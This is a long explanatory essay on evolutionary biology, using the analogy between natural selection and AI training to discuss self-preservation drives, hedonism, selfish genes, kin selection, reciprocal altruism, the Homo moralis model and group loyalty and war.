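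Some writers on AI object to the first half of the usual comparison, which says that evolution optimised people for fitness and got people who want other things. In nineteenth-century English cities, soot darkened the trees, birds spotted pale peppered moths more easily, and dark moths became common. When the air grew cleaner, the pale moths returned. On this view, selection first favoured dark wings and then pale ones, and "fitness" only measures how strongly it favoured each. If dark moths average four surviving young and pale moths three, the dark share of the population will rise from a half to 88 per cent in seven generations. Fitness here describes how fast dark wings spread, and it would be odd to call it selection's goal.

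Selection can even reduce the number of offspring a population produces. Suppose one bush in a thicket grows a trunk and shades its neighbours. It gets more light and leaves more seedlings, so trunks spread. But once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, and each puts energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

The objectors then argue that people have stayed close to what selection actually favoured. It favoured a desire for sex, a wish for children, tenderness towards babies, and many other interests, all of which people still have. Contraception is also a weaker example than it looks, because people limited family size long before it existed. Anthropologists have recorded infanticide in several foraging societies, where a family on the move can carry only a few small children. If people have always weighed children against other concerns, a couple who decide not to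 have any may be acting on the same mix of desires as their ancestors. The objectors find this mildly encouraging about AI, since developers can train a model towards one thing throughout training.

Fitness is not an arbitrary label, although the point about moths is correct. A moth breeder who likes pale wings can choose the colour first, and that choice will raise the fitness of pale moths. In the sooty cities, the difference in fitness came first. Dark moths survived more often, so the population became dark. Both before and after the soot, the favoured colour helped the genes behind it to spread. It is therefore reasonable to say that selection favours whatever spreads genes, as long as nobody takes this to mean that it keeps pushing animals towards one fixed design.

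Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both argue that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster, draw on the comparison with evolution. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes them as arguing that evolution failed to put its target, fitness, inside human minds. People do give up fitness for other things. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes would spend his free time donating to sperm banks, and hardly any men do. Few people would give up enjoying music or scenery for a few more grandchildren. And parents who learned that a treatment would save their daughter's life but alter her DNA would not think they had lost most of what they cared about.

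These examples settle what people want, but not how badly evolution "failed". *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, another LessWrong discussion, includes an argument that humanity is an excellent example of success. On this view, the brain does pursue a complicated proxy that differs from person to person, but the proxy should be judged by its results. By that standard people have done very well, growing from a few million before farming to more than eight billion now.

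The number of descendants is a fair measure of past success, but it is weak evidence about goals. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one because people farm them, and nobody would infer that chickens want to spread their genes. Birth rates have also fallen below the replacement level in many countries, so humans may do worse by this measure in a few centuries. A participant in the discussion of weighting also objects that humans are only one of evolution's products. Most living things are more like bacteria or trees, which have no goals that could differ from fitness. That matters for estimating how often selection produces minds with aims other than fitness, but it doesn't change what happened in the human case.

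Both sides can accept that people have kept their old drives and that the effects of those drives have changed. How much the effects change depends on the kind of drive. The drive to blink produces one particular movement, which has much the same results in an office as it had on the savannah. Curiosity and the fear of death aren't tied to any particular movement, so people have to work out how to act on them. For most of history, people who feared disease could do little more than avoid the sick. The same fear, together with curiosity and concern for others, later led people to develop vaccines and eradicate smallpox. This required no new drive, but someone who had only watched earlier humans would have had great trouble predicting it.

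### Whether more evolution would produce a desire for descendants

If people lack a desire for fitness because their ancestors couldn't represent it or work out how to achieve it, that reason may be disappearing, as the economist Robin Hanson concludes in *On Evolved Values*. He describes present human values as a mess of habits and desires that matches the goal of having many descendants only in the environments where it evolved. He expects a simpler rule to work better in varied and changing environments. With enough further evolution, he expects our descendants to know that they value having more descendants and to reason from there about how to have them.

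This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which the best taste for food shrinks to zero as the animal's understanding becomes perfect. Hanson thinks it applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under almost any government. If a state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval. He thinks evolution could be escaped only if a civilisation-wide government slowed it almost to a stop, and that the resulting stagnation would be too harmful. He allows that there may be many possible equilibria, in some of which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he doubts anyone could maintain one for long.

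Hanson may be right about the direction, but his prediction requires descendants who are intelligent and can also judge the distant effects of their actions well enough to outcompete rivals who simply like food, sex and children. Even a person who knows all about nutrition benefits from hunger, because it prompts them to eat at the right time without having to think about it. Selection would also have to act long enough to replace the old drives, and human societies now change much faster than human genes. People have understood inclusive fitness for about sixty years, but very few of them have adopted it as a goal.

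## Why many evolved drives serve the individual's own body and experience

A mouse can spread its genes by helping its sisters and cousins as well as by having young, yet most of its drives concern only the mouse itself. It eats when its own stomach is empty and runs when an owl swoops at it. The need for separate drives doesn't explain why they are self-directed, because selection might have favoured an urge to feed whichever relative was hungriest.

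### How genes leave a body

The biologist Richard Dawkins distinguishes replicators, things that copy themselves, from vehicles, the bodies that carry them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, he introduced the concept of replicators to extend evolutionary ideas about genes to other things that might evolve. A mouse is a vehicle that lasts a year or two, while copies of its genes may last for millions of years.

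A mouse's genes can almost never be passed on except in an egg or sperm cell, so they all depend on the mouse finding food, avoiding owls and mating. A gene that sharpens the mouse's hearing helps the other genes as much as itself. Dawkins compares genes to rowers, who can win only if the whole boat does.

Most animals also start life as a single cell, and Dawkins argues that this bottleneck gives bodies much of their unity. He imagines two kinds of seaweed. One reproduces by shedding chunks that drift away and grow. Each chunk contains many cells with slightly different mutations, so over generations a single seaweed becomes a patchwork of competing cell lines. A cell line can reach the next generation by filling many chunks, even if it doesn't help the rest of the seaweed.

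The other kind of seaweed reproduces through single-celled spores. All the cells of a new seaweed descend from one spore, so they share the same genes apart from fresh mutations. A cell in the stalk can pass those genes on only by helping the seaweed make spores. Dawkins says that vehicles with a bottlenecked life cycle prospered and became more discrete (quoted in Quotables, 2018). Shortform's *Richard Dawkins*, a summary of his argument, suggests that the bottleneck may be the key to having individual organisms.

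Cancer illustrates what the bottleneck normally prevents. A cancerous cell line multiplies faster than its neighbours but usually dies with the body it is destroying. One exception is a facial tumour that spreads between Tasmanian devils as living cells when the animals bite each other. That cell line has outlived the devil it began in by decades, and it doesn't need any particular devil to stay healthy or have young.

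Ordinary genes are passed on only when the body carrying them reproduces. A drive that kept the body alive until it bred therefore helped nearly every gene in it, so selection could favour complex mechanisms for looking after that one body. It is much less clear whether a trained AI model has anything like a body.

### Signals that reach only one brain

Other bodies may also be worth protecting if they carry the same genes, but an animal can't see genes. It has to identify relatives from clues such as a familiar smell or a shared nest, which can mislead it, whereas it needs no such clues to identify its own body.

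Nine-banded armadillos are a good test because they are born as identical quadruplets. Under Hamilton's rule, a sister's offspring count as much as an armadillo's own. Even so, each armadillo digs up insects for itself. No nerves connect its brain to its sisters' stomachs, so it never feels their hunger. Selection could have favoured more sharing, but the armadillos would have needed some way to tell who was hungry. Responding to their own stomachs is simpler, and when all four sisters are healthy, it feeds them all.

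Protective responses are much older than brains. LeDoux (2012) points out in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* that bacteria withdraw from harmful chemicals and accept nutritious ones. A bacterium only has to react to a chemical touching its surface. Animals with nervous systems have many more signals like this. A mutation can strengthen the response to one of them with much less new machinery than an animal would need to sense the state of another animal's body.

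Pain can also stop people from injuring themselves when information alone would not. The surgeon Paul Brand treated leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and kept injuring them. His team built gloves with pressure sensors that sounded a warning, but patients often heard it and carried on. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. This worked better until patients learned to switch the device off before a task that would trigger it. They couldn't have switched off ordinary pain, which is part of why it protects the hand.

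However, signals inside an animal's own brain can make it look after another animal. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, a paper on the neuroscience of emotion, sorts basic brain processes into bodily drives such as hunger, sensations such as taste that help regulate those drives, and emotional systems. The emotional systems include fear and rage, which protect the animal's own body, but also maternal devotion and distress at separation. When a mother rat carries a stray pup back to the nest, she acts on signals in her own brain, and the pup benefits. So self-directed drives are easy to build because an animal feels only its own pain and pleasure, but not every drive is self-directed.

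### Whether there is a drive to survive

The urge to breathe helps keep people alive, but it depends mostly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, not on the lack of oxygen. A swimmer who breathes rapidly before a long dive lowers their carbon dioxide, and may run out of oxygen and lose consciousness without feeling an urgent need to surface. For most of our ancestors, carbon dioxide rose as oxygen fell, so responding to carbon dioxide was good enough.

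LeDoux's account of the brain suggests that much of self-preservation works like this. He describes separate "survival circuits" for defence, food, water, temperature and reproduction, each with its own triggers and responses. When a circuit becomes active, it raises the priority of some actions and suppresses others. These categories may still be too broad, since LeDoux doubts there is a single circuit for defence. A rat, for example, detects the smell of a predator through a specialised organ in its nose, which sends signals to the amygdala and then the hypothalamus, but it detects other dangers, such as a sudden loud noise or a bright open space, through other senses.

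People also learn to fear some dangers more readily than others. Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, notes that people readily develop fears of snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers, which were probably dangerous to their ancestors. If people had a single drive to avoid death instead, they would presumably fear cars and cigarettes just as readily.

Buss was criticising terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They argue that humans and other animals are strongly disposed to stay alive, but that only humans know they will die. This knowledge could cause overwhelming terror, which people control by believing in a culture that will outlast them and by feeling that they are valuable members of it.

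*On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers test this. In one experiment, Christian participants wrote about either their own death or another topic, then rated two people who were very similar except that one was Christian and the other Jewish. Those who had written about death liked the Christian more and the Jewish person less, while the others rated the two about equally. In later experiments, thinking about death made participants more inclined to believe flattering feedback about their personalities, but not if they had first read an article arguing that near-death experiences prove that consciousness outlives the body.

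The anthropologists Carlos David Navarrete and Daniel Fessler argue that natural selection could not have produced a survival instinct. As Landau and colleagues report their argument, an instinct produces a particular response to particular stimuli, and staying alive requires too many different responses to be a single instinct. A rabbit should freeze if a distant hawk hasn't seen it, run if a fox has, and drink if it is thirsty.

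Landau and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would rule out instincts for language, sociability and aggression, since these are also very general. That is a fair objection to the definition, but aggression is a poor example because, according to LeDoux, it has no single representation in the brain. An animal that attacks prey uses circuits for feeding, one that fights off a predator uses circuits for defence, and one that fights a rival for a mate uses circuits for reproduction. If survival is like aggression, "survival instinct" is a convenient name for several drives with related effects.

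The experiments don't settle the matter either. *What's Death Got to Do With It?* (Hart, 2019) cites a review of 277 experiments that found strong support for the effects of thinking about death. But other researchers found that uncertainty or failure can make people defend their beliefs and self-esteem in much the same way, so death may be only one of many threats that do this. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's classic results, although the theory's supporters disputed its analysis. In 2025 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared this line of research dead, then a week later published a colleague's dissenting reply, *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

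People could have a general desire to live even if terror management theory is wrong about why they defend their cultures. A man who takes blood pressure tablets for thirty years does so because he understands that he could die and doesn't want to, not because he is reacting to something his ancestors feared. The separate mechanisms probably help to explain this desire, because someone who fears drowning, falling and suffocation can recognise that they all threaten his life. His other wishes, such as seeing his daughters grow up, probably help too. We have little reason to suppose that a single desire lies behind the separate drives of animals that can't think about death in general.

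### Where self-preservation stops paying

Even the separate drives protect the body only to the extent that protecting it tended to help reproduction. Buss argues that survival cannot be the "master motive" of any organism, because selection favours survival only when it leads to more offspring. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow and attracts predators, but it helps the peacock reproduce by attracting peahens.

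Pacific salmon are a more extreme case. They stop eating when they return to fresh water, swim upstream on the energy stored in their bodies, and die soon after spawning. To see how this could pay, suppose that a salmon that uses up everything lays 4,000 eggs. Another holds enough back to survive and lays 3,000, with a one in ten chance of making the journey again and laying 3,000 more. On average it lays

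3,000 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 3,300

so selection favours the salmon that dies. If the chance of returning were one in two, the cautious salmon would average 4,500 eggs and selection would favour holding back. Some Atlantic salmon do survive to spawn again.

While mating, a male redback spider somersaults so that his abdomen rests against the female's fangs, and she often eats him. In the 1990s the biologist Maydianne Andrade found that males who were eaten mated for longer and fathered more of the female's offspring than males who survived. Most males die before they find even one mate, so a male who escapes is unlikely to find a second.

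A worker honeybee dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting catches in its skin and tears out of her body. She was unlikely to have offspring of her own, and Hamilton's rule explains how she can still spread her genes by defending the queen's offspring.

None of these animals needs to value something above its life. A male redback spider almost certainly has no idea of death, and so no fear of it to overcome. His ancestors had responses that led them towards the female's fangs, and those responses produced more young than caution would have.

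Buss gives the human example of competitive risk-taking by men, which he thinks brought some of their ancestors status, resources and mates. When he was writing, men died about seven years younger than women on average, and he attributes this largely to that history. Smoking and dangerous work also affected the gap, so it doesn't measure the evolved part alone. But his general argument explains why a stronger desire to live wouldn't always have been an advantage. A woman who cared above all about staying alive would have had good reason to avoid childbirth, which used to kill many mothers.

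### Whether parents want their children safe or want to feel better

A father who gets up to comfort a crying baby may want the baby to be all right, or he may only want to stop feeling distressed. The baby benefits in both cases, but in the second the father's final goal is about his own experience. Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. A hedonist is a perception-based agent, like the ones Dai describes.

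Neuroscience doesn't make hedonism the obvious default. LeDoux (2014) argues that the brain mechanisms that detect and respond to threats differ from those that produce conscious fear. If so, an animal can flee without aiming to end an unpleasant feeling. Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux’s survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, disagrees with LeDoux about whether "fear" should name the feeling or the state that moves the animal, but he allows that this state may occur without a feeling.

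In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that natural selection is unlikely to have made parents pure hedonists. A hedonist who believes his child is in danger must be distressed by that belief, want the distress to end, and believe that helping will end it before he helps. A parent who directly wants the child to be safe can start looking for a way to help as soon as he notices the danger.

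Sober and Wilson think both designs were available to evolution and would use about the same energy, so they compare how reliably each produces help. The hedonist's design can fail in more ways. The danger might not distress him enough, or he might find an easier way to calm down than helping, such as having a drink or putting in earplugs.

They don't deny that parents feel distress or want it to end. They think selection probably favoured having both motives, because one can work when the other fails. Suppose that each motive would lead a parent to help on 90 per cent of the occasions when he notices that his child is in danger. If the failures are independent, a parent with both motives fails to help on only

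0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of those occasions. The improvement is smaller if something like exhaustion weakens both motives at once, and neither is any use if the parent doesn't notice the danger.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that Sober and Wilson's argument assumes the hedonist's belief that helping will bring relief is an ordinary belief, which bad experiences could change. A father who has spent a week failing to soothe a colicky baby might well conclude that helping doesn't make him feel better. But minds also contain states that act like beliefs and hardly respond to evidence. For example, two lines in an optical illusion may still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If selection gave parents a similarly fixed assumption that helping their children brings relief, a hedonist might help as reliably as someone who cared about the child directly.

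Stich is right that reliability alone doesn't rule out hedonism. Pain and pleasure were also much older than human parenting, so it may have been easier for selection to attach them to a child's welfare than to produce a new kind of desire. But a father with a fixed assumption that helping will bring relief may still believe that earplugs will bring it sooner. To make him reliable, selection would also have to stop him from believing this, or keep him distressed until he thought the child was safe. If a drug could make him wrongly believe the child was safe, something would have to stop him from wanting that too. With enough of these additions, he would behave almost exactly like a parent who wanted the child to be safe, and it would be hard to say why relief was still his real aim.

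Sober and Wilson's argument counts heavily against the idea that parents would accept relief from any source. It gives much weaker support to the claim that parents directly desire their children's welfare, although such a desire is the simplest design that would avoid the problem. Behaviour may not show which of the remaining possibilities is true. A dying mother who arranges for a friend to raise her children won't be there to enjoy the result, but a defender of hedonism can answer that she does it for peace of mind in her last few weeks.

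A drive can protect an animal's body even if it aims only at changing what the animal feels. For most of evolutionary history, the only dependable way to stop feeling hungry was to eat, so an animal that wanted only to end the feeling would have fed itself about as well as one that wanted a nourished body. People can now suppress hunger, pain and anxiety with drugs, and some do so even when it harms the body those feelings used to protect.

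### Genes that spread at the body's expense

The genes in a body benefit from the same outcomes when the process that makes eggs and sperm is fair. An animal usually has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each copy has an equal chance of getting into any particular egg or sperm cell. Some genes upset this balance, and biologists call them selfish genetic elements, although they have no motives.

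In mice, a block of genes called the *t* haplotype disables many of the sperm that don't carry it. A male with one copy may pass it to more than 90 per cent of his pups instead of half. This can make up for a large cost to the male. Suppose that an ordinary male fathers 10 pups and passes one of his two copies of a gene to 5 of them. A male with a block of this kind fathers only 6 pups but passes the block to 90 per cent of them:

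6 × 0.9 = 5.4

The block spreads even though its carriers have 40 per cent fewer pups. Most of the male's other genes do worse, because each copy reaches an average of 3 pups instead of 5. Selection therefore favours changes elsewhere in the genome that restore each copy's equal chance of being inherited.

A male mouse carrying the *t* haplotype gets hungry, avoids owls and looks for females, much like any other male. He doesn't want the haplotype to spread. His drives keep him alive and lead him to mate, and the *t* haplotype depends on both as much as his other genes do. Selection can therefore favour a gene that harms the animal without giving the animal any drive to help that gene spread.

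Conflicts between genes may sometimes change how strong a drive is. Some genes in a foetus or baby are active only if they came from the father, and others only if they came from the mother. A mother's later children may have different fathers, so a baby that takes more than its share of her food is less likely to harm copies of its father's genes than copies of its mother's. The biologist David Haig predicted that genes active only when they come from the father would tend to make a baby demand more.

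Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack the working paternal copies of several such genes, suck unusually weakly, as predicted. But they develop an extreme appetite later in childhood, which the simple version of the prediction doesn't explain. One suggestion is that solid food from other sources reduces the demand on the mother, so her genes may benefit from a hungrier child after weaning. Whichever parent's genes strengthen the hunger, the child wants food for itself.

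## Why evolution also built loyalty to kin and group

A baby cries only for her own milk, but she may grow up to share meals with her sister, return favours to her friends and risk her life for her country. These acts use her own resources or put her in danger, so they need a different explanation from hunger.

Suppose two individuals meet, and each can either give or keep. Giving lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the other's by 3, so each gains 2 if both give, and nothing changes if both keep. Whatever the other does, an individual is 1 unit better off keeping. A gene for giving to random members of the species would therefore disappear, even though a population of givers does better than a population of keepers.

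### Giving to relatives

Giving can spread among relatives because they are more likely than random individuals to carry the same gene. The game shows how closely related they must be for this to happen.

Suppose a share p of the population carries a gene for giving, and that everyone plays the game with a relative. Let r be their relatedness. With probability r, the two have the same version of the gene because they share ancestors. Otherwise, the relative is like a random member of the population. A carrier's partner therefore carries the gene with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-carrier's partner carries it with probability (1 − r)p. On average,

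carriers gain 3[r + (1 − r)p] − 1

non-carriers gain 3(1 − r)p

The difference is 3r − 1, so the gene spreads if 3r is greater than 1. For any cost c and benefit b, the same steps give Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

| Receiver | Relatedness r | Advantage of the giving gene, 3r − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | +2 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| Cousin | 1/8 | −0.625 |
| Random member of the population | 0 | −1 |

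Selection favours giving to a sibling in this game but not to a cousin, who would have to receive more than 8 units for each unit the giver lost. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, as Khan recounts in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*. Two brothers or eight cousins would carry, on average, as many copies of his genes as he would lose by dying. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, therefore expected only "a limited restraint" on selfish competition.

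*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food towards a white wall, and each robot could keep the reward for its food or share it among the other seven. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the network's 33 weights. The weights started out random, and the robots that earned the most rewards passed on the most genes. The researchers set the relatedness within groups by cloning robots, and the costs and benefits of sharing by changing the rewards. They tested 25 combinations of these settings, running 20 populations for 500 generations on each.

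Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others. The robots had no way to recognise their clones or remember earlier meetings, so they shared with whoever was in their group. This suggests that when an animal's neighbours are usually its relatives, selection for helping relatives can produce a broader motive to help neighbours.

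Evidence from wild animals is harder to interpret. Some long-tailed tits help to feed the chicks of other pairs, and Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping lowers their survival. But *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* criticises the usual field test, in which researchers take a behaviour that animals already show, estimate r, b and c, and check whether rb is greater than c. The answer can depend on how they define the costs and benefits. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, note that Hamilton originally assumed that costs and benefits simply add up. This assumption fails when, for example, two animals can bring down large prey together but neither can alone. In the game above, giving always has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so the rule applies without this difficulty.

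### Giving to those who give back

People also help unrelated friends. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how selection could favour this if the same individuals meet repeatedly.

Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w that the same two individuals will meet again. A reciprocator gives at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever its partner did last time. Two reciprocators gain 2 each per meeting, and they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. An individual that always keeps gains 3 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and nothing later. Reciprocating is therefore better against a reciprocator if

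2/(1 − w) > 3

which is true when w is above 1/3. If w is 1/2, for example, a reciprocator expects 4 units from another reciprocator, while a keeper expects 3.

The first reciprocators in a population of keepers would lose 1 unit to each keeper they met. They can still spread, even without shared ancestors, if they meet each other often enough. When w is 0.9, two reciprocators who meet gain 20 units each, so a reciprocator comes out ahead if roughly one in twenty of its partners is also a reciprocator.

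Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Indrikis Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, small birds that drive owls away by attacking them together. In the experiment, 32 pairs could help either neighbours that had helped them earlier or neighbours that had not. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped, two stayed at their nests, and none helped those that had not.

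Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, argues that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and some aspects of guilt evolved partly to regulate exchanges of favours between people. Anger at cheats and suspicion of strangers belong to the same system, as do some forms of dishonesty, because a person can also gain by cheating undetected. People can feel these emotions without calculating the value of future favours. A man who visits a dying friend in hospital can't expect the friend to return the visit, but our ancestors' friendships usually lasted long enough for those who cared about their friends to benefit.

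### Which preferences selection favours

Economists have asked, more generally, which preferences will last in games like this one if people inherit their preferences and act on them. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, found that the answer depends on how often people with the same preferences meet.

Let π(x, y) be the fitness an individual gains by doing x when its partner does y. In the giving game, x and y are each player's probability of giving, so π(x, y) = 3y − x. Alger and Weibull consider preferences of the form

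u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is what the individual actually gains, and π(x, x) is what it would gain if its partner acted the same way. The weight on this imagined gain is κ, a number between 0 and 1. An egoist has κ = 0, and someone who only ever asks "what if we both did this?" has κ = 1. Alger and Weibull call anyone with preferences of this form *Homo moralis*, because the question resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act on the same rule.

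Putting the giving game into the formula gives

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)(3y − x) + κ(3x − x) = 3(1 − κ)y + (3κ − 1)x

The individual controls only x, so it gives whenever κ is greater than 1/3. For example, someone with κ = 1/2 who expects nothing back would lose 1 unit by giving, but she would gain 2 if both players gave. She values giving at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½ and keeping at 0, so she gives.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that these preferences are evolutionarily stable when κ equals the degree to which people meet partners who share their preferences. They measure this as the probability that someone with a rare preference meets a partner who has it, minus the probability that anyone else meets such a partner. Among relatives who inherit their preferences, this difference is Hamilton's r.

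Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains why this value is special. Suppose everyone does x, and a few newcomers with a different preference do z. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r, so newcomers gain on average

(1 − r)π(z, x) + rπ(z, z)

Residents who are *Homo moralis* with κ = r already maximise this, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

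The theorem assumes a very large population in which people meet in pairs and both members of a pair have the same options. The options must form a continuous range that includes its end points, such as every probability of giving from 0 to 1. Small changes in behaviour must have small effects on fitness and on how much people like the result. The theorem also assumes that people cannot see a partner's preferences but act as if they know how common each preference is. The result applies only when *Homo moralis* competes with preferences that lead to different behaviour.

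Pure self-interest is stable when like meets like no more often than chance. In many games it stops being stable as soon as like meets like more often than that, but the giving game is an exception. Between cousins, an egoist and a *Homo moralis* with a degree of morality of κ = 1/8 both keep rather than give, so neither does better than the other. Egoists do worse only when relatedness, r, is above 1/3.

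In a 2012 version of the paper, Alger and Weibull show that egoists do worse at any positive degree of relatedness, r, if each person's fitness depends on what the other does and each extra bit of effort is less worthwhile than the last. Suppose that giving an amount of help x lowers the giver's fitness by x² and raises the other person's by 3x. A very small amount of help then barely lowers the giver's fitness. An egoist still gives nothing, but selection now favours giving 1.5r, which is 0.75 for a sibling and about 0.19 even for a cousin.

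The assumption that people cannot see each other's preferences also matters. Alger describes two people fishing in the same lake, where each person's fishing leaves less for the other. When both care only about their own fitness, each puts in 4 units of effort and gains 16. A spiteful person, who likes the other to do badly, puts in about 4.52. If the other person can see the spite, he cuts back to about 3.87 because fishing is now less worthwhile, and the spiteful person gains slightly more than 16. Spite can therefore invade a population of egoists even when the two people are unrelated. When working together is beneficial, visible preferences can favour generosity instead.

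The theorem also doesn't show that people reason like Kant. Someone who places a weight of r on the other player's fitness will make the same choices in the giving game. The two motives can lead to different choices in games that require coordination. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare worth 1, or work together to catch a stag worth 3 to each of them. Two altruists who expect each other to hunt hares will both hunt hares, because going after the stag alone helps nobody. A *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 and the same expectation values the hare at 1 and the stag at ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, and goes after the stag. According to Alger, experiments can distinguish these motives.

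The theorem also doesn't require the shared preferences to be genetic. Alger and Weibull point out that children may learn values from their parents or other people, and that people tend to interact with others from the same area, school, culture or religion. People with similar values therefore meet well beyond the family, which is one reason to expect people to treat members of their own groups better than outsiders.

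### How little it takes to make a group

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues tested whether people would favour a group that had no history or purpose. Coggle's *Tajfel et al (1971)* describes the first experiment, with 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a Bristol school, who came to the laboratory in groups of eight and knew each other well. The boys estimated the number of dots in 40 pictures, and the researchers then divided them, supposedly by whether they had guessed too high or too low. The second experiment used 48 boys and paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers told the boys that their taste in paintings decided their group, but Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* explains that the researchers had assigned them at random.

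Each boy then divided points between two others, never himself, knowing only which group each belonged to. He chose from a grid of paired numbers with an equal split in the middle. One end of a grid might give 19 points to a boy from the chooser's own group and 25 to a boy from the other group, while the opposite end gives them 7 and 1. The first option gives both boys more points, but the second puts the chooser's group ahead.

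The boys tended to favour their own group rather than maximise the total for everyone. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* reports that they cared more about making the gap between the groups as large as possible than about getting more for everybody. Lemyre and a co-author later cited more than 20 experiments, using variants of the procedure, that found favouritism under certain conditions.

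These experiments are good evidence that a trivial label can be enough to make people favour their own group, but they don't show why. The boys may have expected others in their group to favour them in return, which would make their choices partly self-interested. They may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to treat the groups differently. And as teenagers in 1970s Bristol, they had already learned a lot about teams, which may have influenced their choices. If the tendency is partly innate, it can extend to new kinds of groups, since their ancestors can't have been selected for loyalty to people who like Klee's paintings.

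### Altruism and war

Favouring one's own group is puzzling if it puts the individual at a disadvantage. Someone who contributes to the group makes a sacrifice that others avoid, and someone who is hostile to outsiders loses chances to trade with them. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that altruism towards the group and hostility to outsiders could each have helped the other evolve.

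One simulation had 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation. Each individual was either altruistic or not, and either "parochial" (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. An altruist gave up 0.01 units of benefit to produce 0.02 units, which the whole group shared. Tolerant individuals gained from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups. Only parochial altruists fought, because tolerant altruists weren't hostile and parochial non-altruists wouldn't risk their lives for the group.

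*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* sets out the steps of a simulation. In each generation, every group meets another group, and the meeting is more likely to be hostile if either group contains many parochials. A hostile meeting can lead to war, which is more likely when one side has many more fighters. Suppose fighters make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war is then the difference, 20 per cent. If there is a war, the stronger side wins with probability 0.6, and otherwise the result is a draw. About 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die, and a defeated group also loses half of its surviving members. Children of the winners replace the dead. The survivors then share the benefits that altruists produce and have children of their own, and a quarter of each group moves to another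 group. The simulation repeats these steps for 50,000 generations, starting with everyone tolerant and selfish.

The populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 per cent of individuals were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch between them in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. According to a commentary quoted by Bownds (2007), war in only 10 to 20 per cent of encounters can keep parochial altruism common.

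A parochial altruist would have expected more surviving children by becoming selfish or tolerant, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would lose. Parochial altruists still did well because their groups tended to fight and defeat groups with fewer of them, so the benefits of victory went mostly to other parochial altruists. Larger groups and more migration weakened this effect by making the groups more alike.

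Choi and Bowles compare their model with an experiment in Papua New Guinea. People there gave more to members of their own language group, and they paid to punish outsiders who had been ungenerous to members of that group. Choi and Bowles argue that helping relatives can't explain the giving, because each gift cost the giver as much as it brought the receiver, so even a gift to an identical twin would bring the giver's genes no net gain. But a generous impulse that evolved through helping relatives, when gifts usually helped the receiver more than they hurt the giver, could still move people in an experiment where they didn't.

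The simulation shows that altruism and hostility could have evolved together, not that they did. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence for the genes they imagine. In the warlike condition, 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation, and Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans more than three times as high. But archaeologists disagree about how common war was before farming, so that comparison isn't conclusive.

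### Group selection or kin selection

The simulation is part of a long dispute over group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups with it do better than groups without it. The giving game shows how this could work with two groups of ten, one with nine givers and the other with one. Each giver gives once, to a random member of its own group.

| | Average gain of givers | Average gain of keepers |
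|---|---|---|
| Group with 9 givers and 1 keeper | +1.67 | +3.00 |
| Group with 1 giver and 9 keepers | −1.00 | +0.33 |
| Both groups together | +1.40 | +0.60 |

Keepers do better within each group, but givers do better overall because most of them live among other givers. If the groups then stayed separate, keepers would gradually take over each one. Group selection therefore needs something that keeps the groups different, and that need has long been its weak point. Critiques such as The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* argue that when the interests of group and individual conflict, the individual's almost always win. They also say that Hamilton's work exposed the mistakes in the group-selection ideas of the 1960s.

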